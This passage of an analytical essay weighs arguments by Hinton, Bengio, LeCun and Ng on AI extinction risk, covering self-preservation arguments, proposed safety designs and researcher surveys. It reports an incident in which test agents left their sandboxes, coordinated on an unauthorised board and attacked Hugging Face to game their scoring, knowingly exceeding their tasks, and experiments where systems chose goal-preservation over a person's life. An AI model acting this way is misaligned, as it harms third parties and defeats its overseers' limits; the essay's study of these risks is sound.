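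The 2024 essay gives a better version of the argument. Developers give a system a main goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. The problem arises when the system can't easily reach the goal within the rules, because training that rewards success will then favour interpretations of the rules that let it reach the goal. A company's lawyers know what a tax law is for, and they look for loopholes anyway. A system could likewise understand what people want without acting on it, which is the point in dispute. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out a stronger claim that many versions of the warning rely on, that machine learning will generally produce systems with goals other than the ones people trained them to have. That is much harder to establish than Bengio's claim that it might happen.

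He then argues that many goals lead to self-preservation. A system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, and it could do so by controlling people or getting rid of them. One objection is that this applies mainly to systems with open-ended, long-lasting goals. A system that translates a contract has nothing left to protect once it has finished. Developers could also reward systems for accepting shutdown. Bengio grants that future systems may not have human instincts, but says a small minority of people who would welcome AI overlords could deliberately give a system the goal of surviving.

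He has since pointed to experiments too. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him as saying that some AI systems, when forced to choose between preserving their goals and avoiding a person's death, might choose the death. This is evidence that the behaviour can occur, but it shows little about how often the systems would behave like this in ordinary use, because the experimenters left them no other option.

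All of this supports the conclusion that a rogue AI *could* be built, and Bengio claimed no more than that in 2023. His case for making the risk a global priority also depends on how to act under uncertainty. He thinks that when the stakes include extinction, those who say there is nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable.

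Critics compare the precautionary argument with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Bengio replies that the probabilities here aren't tiny, and cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5%. The comparison looks fair if Ng is right that the risk is below one in 10 million, but not if Bengio is right. The precautionary argument can't settle which of them is right, because it depends on an estimate of the probability.

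### Mothers and scientists

Both men have since proposed ways to avoid extinction. Hinton often asks for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In 2025 he told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, that the only example he knows is a baby controlling its mother. At the Ai4 conference that August, he proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems would care about people even after surpassing them. Shein reports in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* that Hinton admitted the idea was still theoretical but called it "the only good outcome".

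Nobody has shown how to build such an instinct. The comparison also has a problem. A baby can get its mother up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. If AI systems looked after humanity in this way, people might survive but permanently lose control.

Hinton has become slightly more optimistic about designing systems that care about people or that only answer questions, according to a machine-written profile accompanying CEOInterviews' *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017). The profile draws on much more recent interviews. It is a weak source, but the claim fits his proposal. He is less hopeful that companies will make the effort. In June 2026 he complained to Fortune (2026) that "everybody's going for more intelligence" without asking what kind of beings they are creating. He seems to think a solution is more likely to exist than he once believed, but that there is less time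 to find it, since he has also shortened his timeline.

Bengio wants to avoid building beings at all. He wrote in May 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, "only a scientific understanding of the world". In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues proposed a system of this kind, which they called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities where the theories disagree. The system would have no goals of its own in the world, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off. It could also estimate the chance that an action proposed by an ordinary AI agent would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

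That year Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build AI of this kind. He has been more hopeful than Hinton. In May 2023 he said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*).

The strongest objection to Scientist AI comes from Bengio's earlier writing. In 2023 he warned that people could easily turn a chatbot into an agent, as the program AutoGPT had done by feeding a language model's answers back into it as instructions. Somebody could presumably do the same with a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Companies also want agents because customers will pay for the work they do. Scientist AI might therefore make safe systems possible without stopping anyone from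 building dangerous ones. Bengio acknowledges this problem for safe AI in general.

### What is a change of mind worth?

Hinton and Bengio gave up comfortable views they had held for decades, and said which observations changed their minds. Bengio has also said what could change his mind back. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he "would really like to be convinced" there is no need to worry, and in a 2024 essay he complains that the optimists can't offer a method for reliably controlling even current systems. This is a reason not to group the two with people who let nothing count against their claims. It doesn't prove good judgment, since people can also change their minds for bad reasons.

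Hinton and Bengio were reacting to the same few chatbots in the same few months, and they were talking to each other, so their changes of mind shouldn't be counted as separate discoveries. Hinton commented on a draft of Bengio's post about rogue AI, and in his August post Bengio credited Hinton's Cambridge lecture for the argument that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. If one of them misjudged how close human-level AI was because of ChatGPT, the other probably made the same mistake. Their concerns did differ somewhat, since Hinton's came from his work on brain-like hardware and Bengio's from his work on reasoning. The second opinion therefore adds something, but much less than if Bengio had reached his view in 2015 without hearing from Hinton.

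The chatbots showed that AI was advancing much faster than either man had expected, which is a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner. They provided much less evidence about whether a superintelligent system would seek control or turn on people. Bengio had read the case for that in Russell's book in 2019, and in 2023 he mainly changed his mind about how soon it would matter. Someone unconvinced by Russell's reasoning about goals could have been just as amazed by ChatGPT and still not have feared extinction.

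## Why do LeCun and Ng reject the warning?

LeCun and Ng both think AI won't wipe out humanity, but for different reasons. LeCun has a theory of how future AI systems will work, and he thinks engineers can make such systems safe. Ng mainly objects to the lack of evidence. As far as he can see, nobody has explained how AI could kill everyone.

### Do clever machines want power?

In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people expect intelligent machines to want power because humans do. Humans evolved in groups where high status brought food and mates, so natural selection gave many of them a drive to dominate. A machine has not evolved this way and would have the drive only if somebody built it in. LeCun often adds that orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, have little interest in ruling each other, and that the most intelligent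 people seldom run countries.

This is a good argument against the scenario in *The Terminator*, but Hinton and Bengio expect a capable system to seek control because control helps with almost any task, not because it would enjoy power. Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in a public Facebook thread in October 2019, which Bengio also joined, using the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. LeCun answered that only a very stupid engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. He seems to accept that a badly designed machine could be dangerous, but to expect that nobody competent will build one.

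According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton bases his concern partly on alarming, unintended behaviour that has already emerged in large language models. LeCun could reply that those models are exactly the kind of system he wants to replace.

### Can engineers build in the right goals?

LeCun described his proposed replacement in a 2022 position paper and now calls it objective-driven AI. The system would use a world model to predict the outcome of various plans, score each outcome, and choose the plan with the best score. Some parts of the score would measure progress on the task, and others would be guardrails that engineers fix in advance.

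Suppose a kitchen robot can bring coffee in two minutes by swinging a hot cup over a toddler's head, or in four minutes by going around the child. If each minute adds 1 penalty point and endangering a child adds 100, the quick plan totals 102 and the slow plan totals 4, so the robot goes around. Training can't change the 100-point penalty, and users can't talk the robot into ignoring it, the way they have talked chatbots into ignoring their rules.

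But the robot also has to recognise when a child is in danger, and it would need a learned network to do this. If the network misses the toddler, the quick plan scores only 2 and the robot goes ahead. A system that searches through millions of plans for the lowest score will also tend to find plans that the network misjudges. So even if the penalty is fixed, when it applies still depends on the network. LeCun's design might well still be safer than a chatbot with instructions. But he can't yet point to a working system with human-level abilities as proof, and he told his audience in Seoul in October 2026 that robots still need a completely new kind of AI.

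The other two Turing laureates have come closer to LeCun on this point than their public quarrel suggests. In 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, an idea he also put to Zhao (*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). LeCun called the proposal a simplified version of what he had recommended for years. Bengio, who is working on AI without goals of its own, told Goldman (2026) that his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin". All three now think safety depends on what designers build into AI, but they disagree about whether designers will make it safe without being forced to. LeCun expects ordinary good engineering to be enough, while Hinton doubts that companies will make the effort.

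### Is AI like a jet engine?

LeCun's favourite example of ordinary good engineering is the jet. In Seoul, according to 박, LeCun said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

The comparison between AI and jets is fair in one way. Nobody proved in 1940 that jets would be safe, and demanding such proof would have stopped a technology that now carries billions of passengers a year with very few deaths. But aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet's fuselage in a water tank until it split, and found that the metal had fatigued. Manufacturers then changed how they built aircraft.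 Engineers could learn from small AI failures in the same way, but not from one that killed everyone or left people unable to correct the system.

Gradual progress helps because small failures would probably come before large ones, but people could still lose control of AI suddenly. A prisoner who gets slightly better at picking locks every week stays in his cell until the week he gets out. Much depends on whether people notice the small failures and act on them.

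### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun is also calm because he thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of AI. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises his view that the heavy emphasis on language models could stall progress towards real intelligence, because these systems don't understand the physical world well enough. In Seoul he said that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly repeats knowledge people have already gathered.

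He supports this with a calculation about data. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in around 20 million bytes a second through the eyes. That makes roughly 10^15 bytes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model at the time. But the volume of raw data is a poor measure of what anyone can learn from it, because most of what a child sees is repetitive (the same kitchen from slightly different angles), and children who are born blind still learn to reason well.

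Hinton disagrees that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. He told the *New Statesman* that this requirement would be "awfully tough on astrophysicists", since they can't act on black holes. In the same interview, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023), he accepted that ChatGPT describes some parts of the world without understanding them.

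LeCun's best-known technical argument is that language models' errors accumulate. A language model writes its answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and each new word depends on the ones before it. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun assumed that every step has some probability *e* of making the answer wrong in a way that later steps can't correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. A model with a 1% error rate would therefore get a 500-step answer right only about 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require redesigning the models.

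The formula is correct, but one of its assumptions isn't. It treats every mistake as permanent, when people and machines can often go back. A programmer who writes a faulty line runs the program, sees it crash and repairs the line. If an agent finds and repairs 95% of its mistakes, only 0.05% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chances look very different:

| Steps | Chance of success with no repairs | Chance if the agent repairs 95% of errors |
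|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 78% |
| 5,000 | Practically zero | 8% |

The last row shows that LeCun still has a point, because a fixed rate of repair only delays the collapse. But an agent can check its work more than once. If a second check catches 95% of the errors that the first one missed, the chance of getting through 5,000 steps rises from 8% to about 88%. This works only if the two checks tend to miss different errors. An agent that misunderstands its task will probably approve the same wrong answer twice.

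LeCun's exception for mathematics and software therefore makes sense, because checking is easiest in those fields. A proof checker or a test program can alert an agent to a mistake straight away. Such feedback is harder to get when running a company, and probably harder still when planning a coup. But by the summer of 2026 agents were working together on complicated projects for days, which shouldn't happen if errors simply piled up. The clearest public example also tests LeCun's confidence in safeguards.

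### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The designers hadn't realised that some of the exercises were impossible, and agents given one of these began looking for ways to cheat. They ended up attacking a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

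OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked failing their own exercises to collect information for the group. Most of the attackers seem to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. (They were wrong about the scoring. They thought the scorer would check how they had got their answers, and OpenAI apparently hadn't set up any such check.)

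LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about incidents like this one. The article's headline applies those words to human extinction, which he also dismissed, but in the text they refer to the incidents. He said that the agents had done exactly what people asked them to, that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed, and that such incidents are entirely preventable.

He is probably right about the sandboxes. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, which Wijk and colleagues understand was not designed to isolate its users from one another. But their investigation can't confirm his diagnosis, because it didn't assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were (Greenblatt, 2026).

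LeCun's claim that the agents did what people asked is harder to defend. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Even if they were still trying to get a high score, as their training had taught them to, that is very close to Bengio's fear of systems that look for loopholes in their rules. The agents also went after login details and shared computing resources because these were useful, which is a small-scale example of Hinton's argument about subgoals.

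Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and the reasons he lists for the attack concern passing a test. His account supports LeCun's view that machines don't crave power, but it also shows that they can do serious harm without that motive. The study is limited because the three researchers spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

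LeCun's word "preventable" also leaves open whether companies will prevent such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants investigators to find out what motives lay behind the misbehaviour and how training produced them, which better sandboxes wouldn't reveal. LeCun himself told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with expecting them to make AI safer than jets.

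### Ng asks for a route

Ng told the Senate forum in December 2023 that he had spoken with many of the leading people who fear extinction and still didn't "get it". He said most of their arguments came down to "it could happen". He compared proving that it won't to proving that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens to find humanity and wipe it out.

This is a reasonable demand to make of anyone who wants governments to act. The usual reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the winning moves, which would take a grandmaster's skill. But the beginner knows that grandmasters exist and that the game has a winner. With AI, people dispute whether anyone will build a system that capable and whether it would act against people at all. Hinton and Bengio therefore don't have to describe exactly how an AI would defeat humanity, but they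 still have to show that such a system will be built and will act against people. Bengio tries to do that in his 2023 essay on rogue AI, which describes specific routes such as an AI-designed virus, so "it could happen" understates his case.

Ng's three-step estimate of the risk relies on multiplication in much the same way as LeCun's error argument. If a rogue system were clever enough to hide its goal from its developers, it would also be more likely to fool the other AI systems that Ng counts on to raise the alarm. The July 2026 incident also gives some reason to doubt three of the views in his statement:

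- He wrote that advanced AI already knows people want it to obey the law and avoid harm. The July agents recognised that they were going beyond their tasks and carried on.
- He expected other leading systems to stop a rogue one. In July, hundreds of agents joined in. They came from one company and mostly from one model, so this says little about how a rival company's system would behave, but it does show that having many AI systems isn't protection if they think alike.
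- He wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone, since nobody regulates electric motors by horsepower. A model still being tested in a company's data centre counted as technology in his scheme. The July agents attacked another company during a test, before anyone had turned the main model involved into a product.

He is more persuasive on biological weapons. He told the senators that ChatGPT can explain how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. Most of the biologists he consulted thought that making such a weapon would be hard even with AI's help. He also suggested that drug companies would start producing many new cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could make new diseases, which would serve as an early warning. Few people in this debate name a sign that others could watch for. This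 one might come late, though, because a new drug has to go through years of trials that a terrorist's virus would not.

To explain why serious people believe in the danger, Ng cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about the chance of a tsunami picture one and then overestimate it. This may explain some of the fear, but people also tend to neglect rare disasters they have never lived through, so psychology alone can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Ng also cites past panics about new technology. According to the Center for AI Safety, he compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

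Ng's phrase "science fiction" adds little to the argument, because an idea's appearance in novels doesn't count for or against it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, when they were still fictional, and the physicist Leo Szilard had read the book before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Ng also told the Senate that AI might help with climate change and pandemics, so governments should count the dangers it reduces as well as those it creates. He mentioned ClimaX, a Microsoft model for studying weather and climate. He is right in principle, but the result depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction, which is the point in dispute. If all other threats to human survival added up to a 1% risk and AI removed them, the total risk would fall by Ng's estimate of the danger from AI but rise to 10% by Hinton's. A weather model also doesn't need to be an agent with goals,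 so people could have many of these benefits without building the systems that Hinton and Bengio fear most.

In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter The Batch, Ng argues that talk of extinction frightens young people away from the field. He told senators that it also distracts politicians from AI products that are risky now. Both are good reasons not to exaggerate, but they aren't evidence about whether the danger is real, and neither is his charge that companies spread fear to shape regulation.

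### When the four argued directly

In June 2023 Ng and Hinton recorded a conversation about these risks. They agreed that AI researchers should try to reach a consensus like the one climate scientists have. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, Hinton worried that as long as researchers split into factions, other people could pick whichever opinion suited them. He and Ng also agreed that the field should settle whether chatbots understand what they say. Hinton thinks they do, because predicting the next word well takes complicated interactions between learned features, which he considers much more than counting which words occur together.

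Ng wrote afterwards that he, too, thought AI models understand the world. Hinton told the *New Statesman* that his dispute with LeCun was "all a question of" whether ChatGPT understands what it says. If understanding were the whole disagreement, Ng should side with Hinton, but he doesn't. Evidently someone can accept that these systems understand a good deal and still see no route to extinction. Ng and LeCun both reject the warning, even though they disagree about one of the main technical questions behind it.

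In October 2023 LeCun posted on Facebook asking experts who didn't believe in the extinction threat to speak up, and Bengio replied there. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* summarises both sides. LeCun wanted more attention to facts and less to hypothetical dangers, and thought people could keep control of AI by developing it openly together. Bengio expected very powerful systems soon and repeated his fears about malicious users and AI self-preservation. Both assumed that people have to keep AI under control, but they disagreed about how soon that would become difficult and whether sharing the technology widely would help defenders or attackers.

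Later that month, Ng accused big technology companies of lying about the risks, and Hinton objected publicly. LeCun didn't go as far. He wrote that some of the industry's leaders were sincerely worried but wrong, partly because they thought superhuman AI was near and would resemble current language models, as VentureBeat reports. He also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and said people can disagree about important things and stay friends.

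### Have they examined the warning or refused to?

A claim fits the fringe pattern better if experts rejected it after looking at the arguments. LeCun has looked at some of them and disagrees on scientific grounds. He debated the coffee robot with Russell four years before most people had heard of the subject, and his answer, that designers can fix a machine's objectives, is backed by a proposed design. His error argument was specific enough to test, and events have since counted against it.

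At other times he has dismissed the warning without engaging with it. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In 2026 he criticized people rather than their arguments, telling Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "deluded" and that some people working on safety suffered from paranoia. He did explain the Hugging Face attack, but his explanation leaves out the most awkward finding, that agents knew they were exceeding their tasks.

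In his Senate statement, Ng examined the extinction warning more seriously than his tone suggests. He published his assumptions so that others could challenge them. He also asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to list possible AI disasters, including extinction, and estimate their probabilities. Geologists don't seek public money to estimate the odds that the Earth is expanding, because their field has rejected the idea. Ng treated extinction risk as a question researchers could usefully study, whatever he expected them to find.

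Ng sounded less open to studying the risk in his Bloomberg interview of September 2026, where he dismissed the warnings as mostly science fiction and a bid for publicity. Constantin remarks that his wording had barely changed in three years. In 2023 Ng could fairly complain that he was being asked to refute a hypothetical. By the time of the interview, investigators had published a detailed account of hundreds of agents ignoring the limits of their tasks, which was directly relevant to the first two steps of his calculation.

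## Where does the rest of the field stand?

The views of four people, however eminent, can't show what a field believes. If hardly any other AI researchers agreed with Hinton and Bengio, the extinction warning could still be fringe, just as the theory that no virus causes AIDS is fringe even though Nobel laureates have supported it. Surveys are the most direct check, but two large ones seem to contradict each other, so each side can easily quote the one that suits it.

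### Asking for a probability

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group interested in the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Each person saw only some of the questions, and 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

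The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60% would have the same median (5%) and mean (16.2%) as the survey, so the median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thought.

AI Impacts asked another group the same question with a limit of 100 years, and the median was still 5%. But when it asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Those answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. AI Impacts had assigned people to the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that they gave a higher number when the question included a mechanism they could picture. Ng made a similar point to the Senate about tsunamis. Depending on the wording, between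 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

About 68% of these people thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take the AI Impacts survey but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other doubters read the questions and left, the results exaggerate the field's concern. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by saying little in its invitations about the survey's content and offering participants $50, but neither measure would have kept Dietterich from declining.

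AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly six in seven did not take part. If half of the participants would have put the risk at 5% or more, that is about 1,390 people, or 7% of those invited. The warning would look fringe if everyone else thought the risk was negligible.

It is hard to believe that the researchers who didn't respond were so different from the participants. If only 10% of everyone invited put the risk at 5% or more, then only about 3.5% of those who didn't respond would have done so, compared with 50% of participants. Busy people ignore surveys for many reasons unrelated to extinction. If those who didn't respond were half as likely as participants to give such an answer, the overall share would still be about 28%, far too high for a fringe claim.

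### Asking for the biggest worry

A team at University College London (UCL) took a different approach in the summer of 2024. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe how they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The 3,718 people who answered it could write whatever they liked, and the team then sorted their answers into categories. This is a selection:

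| Biggest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people named existential risk, fewer than the 190 or so who named hype. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

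The 3.4% is a slightly narrow measure of support for the extinction warning, which also covers a permanent loss of human power. Adding the categories for alignment and control and for disempowerment brings the total to 8.4% at most. It may be lower because the team could put one answer in up to three categories and some worries about control were fairly mild. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who read and sorted the answers for the UCL team, thinks they correct the media's emphasis on extinction. But she also writes that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI.

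Researchers' answers also depended on what they expected AI to become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most things people can), is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the top worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. So researchers disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about whether very capable AI will exist at all, much as Bengio and LeCun do.

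The UCL survey also had a low response rate. The official figure of 7.6% counts everyone who began the survey, but the team analysed answers from only 4.3% of those it invited. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who replied may not be typical.

### How both results can be true

A researcher could think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity and also be certain that criminals already use it to clone people's voices. She would answer "5%" if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, and "fraud" if UCL asked what worries her most. These answers don't conflict, and she could reasonably support spending money on both problems.

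O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts question is the worse one. They object that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair criticism of taking the 5% as a forecast, but it matters less for finding out whether researchers reject the idea of extinction, because anyone who thinks the idea is nonsense can answer zero. The UCL question can't show who rejects the idea, because LeCun and Bengio could both have named misinformation and the team would have counted them together.

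Researchers were already having this argument in 2016, when Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni published the results under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he hadn't asked whether it would be dangerous. A researcher who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away could still want people to work on the risk now.

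### Has opinion moved since 2024?

Respondents to the AI Impacts and UCL surveys answered before AI agents began working on their own for days, and before hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. A more recent survey suggests that concern has grown. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems.

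In the UCL survey two years earlier, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should develop as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Wanting to slow or stop development is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, so a rise from four in ten to more than half would be a real change if the two groups were similar. But the two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the size of any change is unknown.

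"Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a ban. Someone might choose it because they fear for jobs or think companies release unreliable products. The result is evidence against the idea that the field sees nothing to worry about, but it doesn't measure how many people expect extinction.

Experts on AI risk are more worried than AI researchers in general. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study of 272 of them from industry, academia, government and the wider community. It was a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which people can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to MIT Sloan, whose researchers helped run it, the experts put catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have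 the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that they thought the chance of these harms was above 10% even with some mitigation.

Those are probabilities of catastrophe, which most people would survive. The experts also chose to work on AI risk, many presumably because it already worried them. They may know the subject better than a typical computer scientist, but their answers can't show what the whole field thinks.

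### Other eminent names

Michael I. Jordan, a statistician at Berkeley and one of the most influential figures in machine learning, doubts that superintelligence deserves so much attention. He supervised Ng's doctorate, and Bengio was a postdoctoral researcher in his group. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Jordan described an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots and said that the risk of Down syndrome had gone up to one in 20. Jordan discovered that the statistics behind this figure came from older, lower-resolution machines, so the spots were probably noise. He argued that society should learn to build reliable systems for such decisions before it worries about machines that imitate people.

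Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand what people meant by their instructions. Bengio's point about lawyers and tax loopholes is also a reply to this argument. Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023. Other critics, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, say that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers.

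Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of deep learning, is harder to assign to either side. He thinks that language models are too unreliable to lead to general intelligence and that literal extinction is unlikely. Yet he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, because he thought unreliable systems were dangerous too.

The people who warn of the risk are just as distinguished. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook from which a generation of students learned AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation, has joined Hinton and Bengio in warning that people could lose control of AI. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers, which made chatbots like ChatGPT possible. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In September 2026 he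 joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios.

A list like this shows that Hinton and Bengio are not isolated geniuses with an eccentric late interest, and that LeCun and Ng are not isolated either. It cannot show which side is larger, because anyone could keep adding names.

### Counting signatures

Open statements have become much more ambitious since the one-sentence appeal of 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed, as did Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and, eventually, more than 100,000 other people. Most signers aren't AI researchers, so the total measures public feeling.

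*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is more informative about the field because all 1,171 signers worked for frontier AI companies. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

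The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive, and a vice president of AI research at Meta. No Meta executive had signed the 2023 statement, but by 2026 some of the company's senior researchers were publicly worried about losing control of AI.

The statement doesn't mention extinction, and Fortune (2026) calls its wording careful and slightly vague. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a rapid cycle of self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a milder reason for signing, saying that the statement helps people recognise a possible need for coordination. Each man counts as one signature in the total, though Gao expressed more fear than Schulman.

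Nobody can turn 1,171 signatures into a share of opinion without knowing how many people could have signed. The signers would be about 6% of 20,000 eligible employees at the companies, but 29% if the relevant group were 4,000 researchers. Employees who didn't sign may disagree, but they may also have worried about their careers or been on holiday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed a view similar to the signers' on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

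In September, 22 researchers warned in a joint paper that a loss of control over AI could, in the most extreme case, end in human extinction. The Korean outlet iNews24 reports that they included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper gives some of the figures behind their concern. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The group expected AI to automate most complex research and development projects within two years. They proposed that regulators station inspectors inside AI companies and be able to reduce or suspend development work.

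These figures are about the speed of AI research, not whether the resulting systems would turn against people. Pachocki and Clark had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so adding together the signatories of different documents would count some people twice.

People who warn about a danger don't always stay away from it. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and four months later, in November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company for pursuing AI that can build its own successors.

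### A resignation at Anthropic

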